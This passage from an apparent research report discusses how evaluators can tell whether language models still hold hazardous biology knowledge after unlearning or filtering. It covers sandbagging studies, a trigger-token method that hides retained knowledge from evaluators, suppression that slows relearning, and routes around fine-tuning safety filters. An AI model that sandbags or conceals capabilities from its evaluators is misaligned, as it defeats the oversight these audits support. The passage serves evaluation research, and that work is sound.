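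The invented 0.90 is plausible, since the filtered and circuit-broken models of O'Brien and colleagues gave nearly equal scores. A lemma in Srivastava's paper shows how weak such evidence is. When two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule for telling them apart errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV (total variation distance) measures how much the probabilities of the observed results differ between the two. Here TV is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the evaluator would be wrong 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

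Asking more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise, but that would not help much to tell the two kinds of model apart if both score at chance. The evaluator needs a test on which they would behave differently, such as the open-book test or a search for traces that unlearning may leave in a model's text.

An earlier copy of the model could also help. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints, saved copies from various points in training, among the forms of black-box access. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining should answer the hazardous questions if the developer removed the knowledge later by unlearning, and should fail if the developer had filtered the data. The evaluator would have to trust that the released model was trained from that checkpoint. It also matters how the developer made the helpful-only version. If that version lacks both the refusals and the unlearning,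 its answers reflect the model before unlearning rather than the released one.

### A model that holds the knowledge and scores 18%

A model trained with Token Inoculation, a method published in July 2026, can score low on questions about hazardous knowledge even though the method deliberately keeps that knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that a model refuses more selectively when it retains the knowledge it has to withhold, whereas ordinary refusal training and unlearning also damage its answers on harmless biology.

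The researchers continued training existing models on biology papers, with a special token in front of each sentence that an automatic score flagged as hazardous. Then they fine-tuned the models on 2,000 questions with the token placed just before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token. In normal use the token is absent and the model refuses. The company serving the model can insert the token at the start of the model's reply, but a customer can't.

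This lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, from 79.2% to 17.9%. The four other models Lee and colleagues treated scored from 17.4% to 30.2%. In a separate test in chat format, the Qwen model refused 86.3% of the questions and got 10.1% right. When given the token, it refused none and got 80.4% right.

An evaluator without the token could still have caught this by counting refusals separately. The model answered 13.7% of the questions and got about 74% of those right, where guessing would give 25%. The questions it answered may have been easier, so the 74% isn't a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the whole test, but it shows that the model has substantial knowledge of the subject.

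The same calculation distinguishes the Token Inoculation model from a version unlearned with RMU. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and had another language model grade the replies, the Token Inoculation model was right on 5.3% of the hazardous questions and the RMU model on 8.4%. The Token Inoculation model looks slightly less knowledgeable on those figures because it refused 87.9% of the questions, while the RMU model refused almost none and got most of them wrong. Among the questions each one answered, the Token Inoculation model was right about 44% of the time, much like the original model (43%), and the RMU model about 8%.

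Counting refusals works here because the model refuses openly. If a developer had trained it to pick an option at random, the evaluator would have seen a chance-level score. Guessing the trigger token wouldn't have helped either. When the researchers typed it into the question, as a customer might, the refusal rate rose slightly to 88.8%. After they gave the open-ended version an extra round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts, it got only 1.3% of the hazardous questions right without the token, but 43.6% with it.

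Lee and colleagues state that the knowledge remains in the model, and they don't consider attackers who have the weights. The risk for an evaluator is that a developer reports the low score without mentioning the token.

### What a score below chance suggests

A score of 18% on a four-option test of this length is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck. The model may know the answers and be avoiding them. Clinicians reason this way about patients who may be faking memory loss. They expect someone who has truly forgotten to do about as well as a guesser, so they take a much lower score to mean that the patient recognises the right answers and avoids them.

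With language models, there are more ordinary explanations for a below-chance score to check first. One is that refusals count as wrong answers, which is why the 17.9% for Token Inoculation falls below chance. Another is that unlearning has damaged the model more generally. Lee and colleagues also applied an unlearning method called NPO to a different model, Phi-4-14B, which then scored 18.7% on the hazardous questions and 16.8% on harmless ones, so it had evidently lost more than biology. A third is that the model may avoid the longest option. That option is correct in 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions, so a model that avoided it and chose evenly among the other three would score 18% without knowing any biology.

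Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether the clinical reasoning carries over to sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. He told three small open models to do badly on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. None of the twelve scores was significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mostly by choosing the fifth or sixth option whatever the question. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions where the fifth option was correct.

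Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B fell to 2.4% on economics questions and Phi-3.5-mini to 3.0%. A score far below chance, excluding refusals and invalid replies, therefore suggests that the model has information about the answers. The absence of such a score is only weak evidence that a model isn't holding back. Cacioli suggests also looking for a shift in which answer positions the model favours. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), concedes that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one. The models tested were small and were following a prompt, and larger ones may underperform more skilfully.

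### Are queries enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that answers to queries are not enough to judge a model. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to rely on hunches about which prompts matter, and their conclusions depend on those choices. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Token Inoculation fits this argument because the evaluators could not type the input that matters, however many prompts they tried.

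In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any audit needs at least query access. They say an auditor can't tell how a model behaves from its training data, training code and architecture, because the same data and code can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Queries test the particular model that people will use. They also reveal few trade secrets, and the same test works on models of very different design. Cen and Alur compare an auditor with query access to someone who can crash-test a car, and one with the weights to someone who can also inspect every part.

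The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that query access is not always sufficient. But Cen and Alur go too far in saying that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. The guarantee holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the tested version is the one the public gets. Evaluators need that version to judge whether a customer could extract hazardous facts. To judge whether the model has those facts, however, they need a helpful-only version, which will not be deployed, so the guarantee does not apply.

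Queries can support a fairly strong conclusion about what an attacker who has only the product could extract. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators of misuse need only find what attackers could find, which is easier when the evaluators have models without safety training and the attackers don't. They doubt that current evaluations meet even this standard, and the evaluators' advantage disappears if someone steals the weights.

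It is harder to judge whether the weights hold the knowledge, and the judgment depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a starting presumption, much as a court presumes innocence. If regulators presume that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, a few correct answers that it couldn't have guessed are enough to overturn the presumption. If they presume that it has the knowledge, the developer must produce a result that would be unlikely from a model that was hiding it. A chance-level score doesn't meet that standard, because a model that kept all its knowledge through unlearning could produce it just as easily as a model that lacked the knowledge.

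## What can be learned by fine-tuning through a developer's API?

Fine-tuning can help distinguish an unlearned model from a filtered one because it can undo suppression. But it can also teach the model the facts that the evaluator is testing. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by training on one set of facts and testing on another.

### Retraining on known facts

Their test, which they call retraining on T (RTT), has four steps:

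1. Collect facts that the developer says the model no longer has, choosing them so that knowing some gives no help in guessing the others.
2. Divide them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
3. Fine-tune the model on the facts in T.
4. Ask the model about the facts in V, which the fine-tuning did not include.

Two of their facts are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first does not help a model infer the second. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn both, and an evaluator trains it on the first and several hundred similar facts. If the model then dates Pac-Man and most of the other events in V correctly, the training can't have supplied those dates, so the weights must already have held them.

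Training on T can recover the facts in V because the developer applied the same unlearning procedure to both. Many such procedures act on a whole subject at once. RMU, for instance, disturbs the model's activations on any text about the subject. Training the model to answer the questions in T has to overcome that disturbance, which tends to make the facts in V accessible too.

Deeb and Roger describe the test as a contest. The developer looks for the unlearning procedure U* that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest expected accuracy on V:

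U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[Accuracy on V of Attack_T(U(θ))]

Here θ stands for the weights before unlearning. The attacker gets the unlearned weights U(θ) and the facts in T, and the expectation E averages over random splits of the facts. RTT is one of the attacks covered by the maximum, so its score is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. RTT suits fine-tuning access because the evaluator only has to upload T and then question the resulting model about V.

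### What came back after unlearning

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Facts | How they kept T from giving away V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Exact years are hard to guess from one another |
| MMLU | Questions from the broad academic test | They grouped the subjects into ten categories with little overlap, using four for T and another for V |
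| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | They started from 3,260 questions and dropped near-duplicates and those testing a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | They drew the years at random |

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, used four of them (628 questions) as T and the fifth as V, then repeated the test with a different part as V.

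They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the target facts worse while still predicting other text well. The other trains it on sentences that state wrong answers. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions with four options, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at one question format.

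Deeb and Roger kept only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to retain. RMU and gradient difference lowered scores on the target facts a lot, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. On the first three datasets, whose facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining on T then restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's for every method.

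Stronger unlearning still left much of the target information in the model. On the Years dataset, RMU was strengthened until the model scored 25% on the material it was meant to retain, no better than guessing. This ruined the model for other purposes, but its accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining.

They also tried to make RTT fail. First they taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the information had to still be in the frozen layers. The model had to keep answering about other invented people, so it could not just stop giving birthdays. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on the others. RTT then raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

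The other attempt used RepNoise, a defence designed to make fine-tuning harder by adding noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. RTT extracted as much from the defended model as fine-tuning did from the original, after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths than Deeb and Roger used elsewhere.

### Recovery rates and the control they need

The 88% figure is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as

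recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT).

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format should help both. But the rate isn't the share of facts that came back, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The invented numbers below show the effect of guessing.

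| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy on V before RTT | Accuracy on V after RTT | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 77% | 92% |
| Never learned T or V | 25% | 28% | 33% |

The model in the last row has nothing to recover, but its recovery rate is still 33%. Subtracting its 28% score from the other two scores gives (77 − 28)/(84 − 28), or 87.5%, which is a better estimate of how much of the lost knowledge returned. The correction changes little in this example because nearly all the knowledge came back. It would matter much more if the unlearned model had scored 40%, because the formula would then give 48% and the corrected figure would be 21%.

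The model that never learned either set is the control for the test. If its score on V rises after training on T, then some facts in V can be inferred from those in T, or the questions contain patterns that a model can learn without knowing the subject. Deeb and Roger ran this control with a model they had not taught any of the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, 6 points above chance, but their estimate of the uncertainty is up to 5.5 points, and they reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which raises scores. The birthdays therefore seem to be independent. A control for the real facts is much harder to find, since any ordinary model has been trained on text about the 20th century.

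Without a reference model as a control, a recovery rate can be badly misleading. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues described earlier, the filtered model was trained on some of the questions and then scored 76% of the unfiltered model's score on the held-out ones. An evaluator who read that 76% as a recovery rate and had no reference model could easily accuse an honest developer of hiding knowledge.

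For biology, an evaluator can run the control on the public Deep Ignorance models, although a larger commercial model might learn a test's patterns faster. The evaluator can also write invented facts in the same format and run the procedure on the commercial model. Any rise in the score on the invented V must come from the format or from general test-taking, since nobody could know the answers. This doesn't check whether the real facts in T help with the real facts in V.

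### Facts added by fine-tuning

Random Birthdays gave a different result from the other three datasets. Because the people in it were invented, Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on their birthdays before unlearning them. After RTT, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods appear to have removed most of the information.

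An earlier version of the experiment led to the opposite conclusion. Some names in its dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that further training easily reverses, which would fit the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found. There was only one dataset of this kind, so it is also possible that its random, unconnected facts were easier to remove. Either way, a developer that unlearns recently added facts has chosen an easier case, and its success is poor evidence that the same method would remove knowledge from pretraining. The same doubt applies to benchmarks of invented authors, including the one on which Reisizadeh and colleagues reported almost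 no leakage, because a model can only have learned about such people from added training.

### When accuracy on V does not rise

A flat score on V has three possible explanations. The evaluator may have trained the model too little or with the wrong settings, the training may have worked on T without carrying over to V, or the weights may not hold the facts.

The first is the easiest to check. If the model still can't answer the questions in T, the training has not worked and the test provides no evidence about V. If it answers T perfectly, it may have trained for too long and memorised the answers, so the evaluator also needs to look at earlier stages of the run. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded accuracy after each of six passes through the data. Their experience with RepNoise suggests that a developer's defences can make a wider search necessary. Much less training may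 be enough if a model is deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which training on one correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, although it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

Failure to carry over is harder to rule out. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then leave the others hidden. Their test with the frozen layers gives some reassurance, but they say it is unclear how far it applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways. Planting invented facts, suppressing them and checking whether RTT recovers them is an unreliable way to measure this risk. As the birthday results show,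 the suppression might erase the planted facts, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that RTT had missed hidden knowledge.

Even a sound test can miss some surviving knowledge. With 157 four-option questions, a model could know 14 of the answers, guess the rest and still have an expected score within the range that covers 95% of pure guessers. The result also does not extend to skills.

Still, a negative result from RTT can be much stronger evidence than a chance-level score on ordinary questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RTT fails to reveal suppressed knowledge 10% of the time, and that a model without the knowledge stays at chance after RTT 95% of the time. A chance-level score after RTT is then 9.5 times as likely from a model without the knowledge as from one with suppressed knowledge. An evaluator who started with even odds should then be about 90% confident that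 the knowledge is absent. In the earlier example with a helpful-only model, the ratio was only 1.06.

The conclusion depends heavily on how often RTT misses suppressed knowledge. If it missed half the time, again an invented figure, the same result would raise the probability that the knowledge is absent to only about 66%. Deeb and Roger's experiments support a low miss rate for the three methods they tested on knowledge from pretraining, but they can't establish a low rate for an undisclosed method, especially one a developer designed to survive fine-tuning.

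With a suitable control, a clear rise on V shows that the model had the knowledge, which rules out a filter that caught everything. It doesn't show whether the developer had used unlearning or refusal training, because fine-tuning on T can undo both. If a helpful-only version had already failed the questions in V, refusal would be an unlikely explanation and suppression a likely one.

### What commercial services allow in late 2026

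All of this assumes that a developer's fine-tuning service will accept the data, train the right model and let the evaluator query the resulting model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, one of the best-known of these services. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also shut out those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to test it.

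The choice of models is also narrow. OpenAI's guide to training on example answers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists only GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. Fine-tuned versions of nano will be shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The guide doesn't list any of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI recommends as replacements. A result for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, would be weak evidence about whether a newer model lacks hazardous knowledge.

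Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform. In May 2026, the models listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, along with four open models, which evaluators could fine-tune on their own computers. Fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private preview, and Microsoft announced that month that it had become generally available, though access was still gated. The only method for GPT-5 is reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the model produces several answers to each prompt and a grader written by the customer scores them. An evaluator could write a grader that rewards correct answers to T and then test on V. But if the model never produced a correct answer to T, the grader would have nothing to reward.

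The limits on training settings are less of an obstacle. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and files smaller than 512 MB, and 628 questions fit easily within those limits. Customers can set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier on the learning rate, so they can do much of the search that Deeb and Roger recommend. Microsoft trains only LoRA adapters, not the model's full set of weights. Both companies keep copies of the model from only the last three passes, so an evaluator who wants to test earlier stages has to run shorter jobs.

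Customers can't write their own loss function, the formula that training minimises. OpenAI accepts three methods: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The first is enough for RTT. Deeb and Roger got the best recovery by training on the question as well as the answer. An evaluator could try to reproduce this by repeating the question inside the example answer.

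### Screening before, during and after training

Safety checks are a bigger problem for tests of hazardous knowledge. For GPT-4o and GPT-4, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks whose thresholds customers can't change. The service first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and rejects the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too common. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including instructions for illicit acts, and blocks models that fail.

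The check after training can prevent an evaluator from completing RTT. A successful test makes the model output information that it previously withheld, and if that information is hazardous, the service may block the model before the evaluator can ask any questions about V. The block would suggest that training had changed the model's behaviour, but it would not show whether the model contained the facts in V or had only become less likely to refuse.

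A provider's safety checks can also block fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that the service rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini although OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model trained with the same data, seed and settings as an earlier one failed a safety check that the earlier one had passed. These are individual complaints, but the second shows that an evaluation could be hard to repeat when the provider can change its checks without notice.

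Filters may also apply when the evaluator questions the fine-tuned model. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers that exceed a severity threshold and returns an error naming the category. The evaluator has to record these errors, like refusals, separately from wrong answers.

Microsoft's service may offer a way around the output filter. After each pass through the data, it reports the average loss on a validation file that the customer supplies. The loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the answers in that file. An evaluator could run the same job twice with the same seed, once with the correct answers to V in the validation file and once with plausible wrong ones. A consistently lower loss for the correct answers would be evidence of knowledge even if the model never stated them. The wrong answers would need to sound as natural as the correct ones, and the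 service might still reject a hazardous file.

The evaluator chooses a model by name and has to trust that the service trains the same checkpoint the public uses. If the service starts from a copy made before unlearning, RTT will reveal knowledge that the released model may lack. If the copy has had more unlearning than the released model, RTT could miss knowledge that the released model still has. A provider could also mix its own safety examples into the evaluator's data. As a partial check, the evaluator could train the model very lightly on a few neutral examples and compare the result with the public model. Large differences would suggest that the weights differ, but similar answers would not prove that they were the same.

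### What unfiltered access would add

Charnock and colleagues classify "unfiltered fine-tuning", meaning training on any data the evaluator chooses, as grey-box access. They call fine-tuning white-box only when it uses a custom loss function. The table compares unfiltered fine-tuning with an ordinary commercial service, and assumes that the developer also lets the evaluator question the fine-tuned model without safety blocks.

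| Test | Commercial fine-tuning service | Unfiltered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RTT on harmless facts, such as dates | Possible | Possible |
| RTT on public stand-in questions, such as WMDP-Bio | Possible if the data and the resulting model pass the checks | Possible |
| RTT on the hazardous facts themselves | Likely to be blocked | Possible |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Possible | Possible |
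| Training with a custom loss function | Not available | Not available |

RTT on dates is useful mainly for checking the method, since a developer who has unlearned weapons biology will have left the dates alone. Stand-in questions are therefore the best material for an evaluator who has access only through a commercial service. They can reveal an unlearning method that suppresses the whole subject, but they may miss one that targets a narrow set of dangerous details and leaves the surrounding biology intact. Only RTT on those details would test for that.

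Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. They consider it especially valuable where customers can fine-tune the model, because the evaluator is then testing something an attacker could also try. They also warn that leaks of the evaluator's datasets and methods for getting past safeguards could help people misuse models. For RTT on hazardous facts, the training file would contain dangerous information, so the developer and the evaluator would have to protect it as carefully as the model.

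## How can recovering old knowledge be told from teaching it afresh?

Retraining on known facts can distinguish recovery from new learning only where learning one fact doesn't help with another. In much of a hazardous subject, papers share vocabulary, methods and reasoning, so training a model on some of them helps it with the rest. An evaluator who fine-tunes on these papers will see the score rise whether the weights already held the knowledge or the training supplied it. The obvious clue is speed, since recovering knowledge ought to take less training than learning it.

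### Relearning curves

A relearning curve plots a model's score, or its loss on unseen text, against the amount of fine-tuning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss should drop steeply at the start if training only has to undo a disturbance, but gradually if the model has to learn the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports this pattern for medical text, where the loss of models treated with RMU fell almost immediately, while that of models trained on filtered data declined more slowly.

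The number of training steps means little by itself, because it depends on how much text each step uses, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). In *DETER*, a filtered model with 113 million weights needed 130,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart when both the original training and the fine-tuning used the Muon optimiser. With AdamW, a more common optimiser, the figure was 270,000. Rosati and colleagues changed how fast a model learned during fine-tuning by rescaling its weights in a way that left its answers the same.

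Suppose, as an invented example, that a tested model reaches a given score after 100 training steps. If a filtered reference model takes 110 steps under the same settings and an unlearned one takes 10, the tested model seems to be learning the subject for the first time. If the filtered reference takes 2,000 steps instead, the tested model's 100 steps suggest that it is recovering old knowledge. The reference models also need to be similar in size to the tested model. *Shaping capabilities* found that larger models catch up after fewer tokens in proportion to their original training, so a large commercial model might learn the subject faster than a small public reference even if it had never read about it.

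### How much filtered models differ from one another

Filters usually discard whole documents. *Shaping capabilities* compared this with filtering individual tokens, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The aim was to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. In one version of token filtering, loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version, removal, also skips this training, and it replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

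Measured by loss, the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The fraction for document filtering was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one token-filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

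The researchers then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Among the models with 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model caught up first even though it started with a much higher loss.

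Relearning speed differs by a factor of almost nine across the filtered models, but by a factor of only 1.5 between document filtering and RMU, which is less than the difference made by changing the optimiser in *DETER*. A relearning speed close to that of one filtered reference model is therefore weak evidence of filtering, unless the reference used the same kind of filter.

### A model that saw the material and relearned slowly

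*DETER* goes further and shows that slow relearning and a clean training history need not go together. Two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, trained models of four sizes from scratch on educational web pages, again with medicine as the target. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and discarded the highest-ranked fifth of the text. In a test on labelled pages, this cut removed 99% of the medical ones.

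They then took one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps, using the most medical of the discarded pages, which together made up 5% of the original text. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the words on the page become less likely. This added about 2% to the computation, and the models' loss on ordinary text stayed within 0.04 of the unfiltered model's.

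For comparison, the researchers trained models with document filtering alone and with token filtering. They also applied RMU to the document-filtered models, with as much medical text as the gradient ascent had used. They then trained each model on PubMed papers until its loss on unseen papers matched the unfiltered model's. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached this loss fastest and averaged three runs.

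| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

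At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn the material as the model with document filtering alone, even though it had been trained on medical pages throughout and the filtered model on almost none. An evaluator who took slow relearning as a sign that a model had never been trained on the material would have wrongly concluded that the suppressed model had less exposure to it.

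Suppression also made relearning harder in a 113-million-weight model trained on the whole collection, including the medical pages. This case is more worrying because ordinary training on those pages could easily have stored their content in the weights. The researchers suggest that a larger model might have room to keep medical knowledge despite the suppression. They leave open whether their models relearn slowly because less knowledge remains or because the weights organise it differently, so relearning speed cannot settle whether the knowledge is still there either.

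Suppression after pretraining slowed relearning far less. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-weight filtered model, it needed 1.06 times as much text to catch up as before, compared with 13.5 times with suppression during pretraining. A developer who wanted relearning to be slow would therefore have to plan for it from the start, or use some other trick such as rescaling the weights.

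A model's loss before fine-tuning does not predict how long the suppression will last. In one variant, ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the optimiser's running record of past changes. This raised the PubMed loss of a 113-million-weight model to 11 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 when the records were separate. Nearly all the extra loss vanished within a few fine-tuning steps, and both versions then needed about 1.6 times as much text as the filtered model.

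Some of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is two or three steps and 0.15 million is three or four. The gap between filtering alone and filtering with RMU is about one step. The gap to the suppressed model, which took about 51 steps, is much more reliable, although the researchers trained each model only once and tested only medicine. Suppression slowed relearning, but the 2.09 million tokens needed were still only 0.01% of that model's original training text.

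### Why one filtered model catches up in three steps and another holds out

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the models still fell short of the unfiltered one. The filtered model in *DETER* caught up after training on about 3,000 times less text. Most of this apparent conflict probably comes from what the researchers measured.

*DETER* counts a filtered model as caught up when it predicts PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model does. Filtering had raised the largest model's loss on those papers by only 0.21. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the filtered model gave each actual next token, on average, about four-fifths of the probability the unfiltered model gave it. A model can close a gap this small by learning the vocabulary, layout and stock phrases of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked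 for specific answers, which a model cannot get from style.

*DETER* also reports the loss on correct answers to medical questions, measured without showing the answer options, and the results support this explanation. The table shows how much higher each 521-million-weight model's loss was than the unfiltered model's.

| Model | Excess loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Excess loss when it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed |
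|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 5.33 | 2.32 |

By the time the filtered model caught up on PubMed text, its loss on medical answers had risen slightly. It had learned to predict medical papers without learning the medicine needed to answer the questions. The RMU model improved a great deal but stopped close to the filtered model's level, as one would expect if fine-tuning had undone the RMU and left the filtered model. An evaluator who tracked only the PubMed loss would have missed both results.

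The breadth of the subject probably matters too. Almost any medical paper helps a model predict another, and the model has already learned some of the basics from the biology pages that the filter left in. A question about one particular finding is harder to prepare for, because only a few documents may contain the answer.

The models also differ in scale. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The largest in *DETER* trained on about 21 billion tokens, so its unfiltered counterpart had less medical knowledge and was easier to match. The two amounts of fine-tuning differ by a factor of 3,000 in tokens, but by only a little over 100 as a share of the original training text. Size alone is a poor explanation, though, because larger filtered models in *DETER* caught up slightly faster.

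Medical pages that the filter missed could also have made relearning quick, by teaching the model a good deal of medicine, but they are unlikely to be the main cause because *DETER* used a strict cut-off. Only 1% of the medical pages remained, whereas the setting that best balanced missed pages against wrongly discarded ones would have left in 15%. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each one contributed is uncertain, but the results on medical answers are direct evidence that the choice of measure matters.

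### The objection that the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many relearning tests put new information into the model. A correct answer after such a test may therefore come from the test itself rather than from knowledge that remained after unlearning.

Feng and colleagues experimented on Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark of invented authors existed, so it could not have learned anything about them. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of the authors to recover, so the questions must contain patterns that carry over from one to another. If the split was by question rather than by author,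 some held-out questions would also have been about authors in the training set.

This is a serious problem for tests that lack a control, but it doesn't rule out the whole approach. A model that had never learned the random birthdays Deeb and Roger invented could infer little about them.

Prompts found by automated search can also carry information. Feng and colleagues consider a string of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, which can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. In an earlier experiment, such a string raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Recording the answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would take roughly 1,430 bits, which would fit in the string.

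That calculation shows only what is possible. The search had used fewer than ten of the questions, and those could not have revealed the answers to the others. But it had also used the model from before unlearning, which could have supplied them. To show that prompts can carry answers over from another model, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string that worked on that model. Placing the string before the questions raised the score of the ordinary version of the same model from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this gain could have come from the ordinary model making better use of biology it already knew.

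The answer format also changed the conclusions. With one optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when its answers were taken from the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning restored much more of the original accuracy when answers were scored by letter than when they were scored by the probability of each answer's text. In another experiment, relearning took fewer examples when the retraining data matched the format of the unlearning data. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developer used for unlearning may therefore underestimate how easily the knowledge returns.

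Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. A test should add as little information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*), and it should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form answers (*downstream task awareness*). They also recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may supply, and report results across several answer formats.

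### Tests that supply little or nothing

A short, ordinary question gives the model almost no information, so a correct answer that it could not have guessed is evidence that it already had the knowledge. Correct answers after fine-tuning on unrelated text are nearly as strong evidence, provided that a reference model trained on data without the hazardous material does not improve on the same questions after the same fine-tuning.

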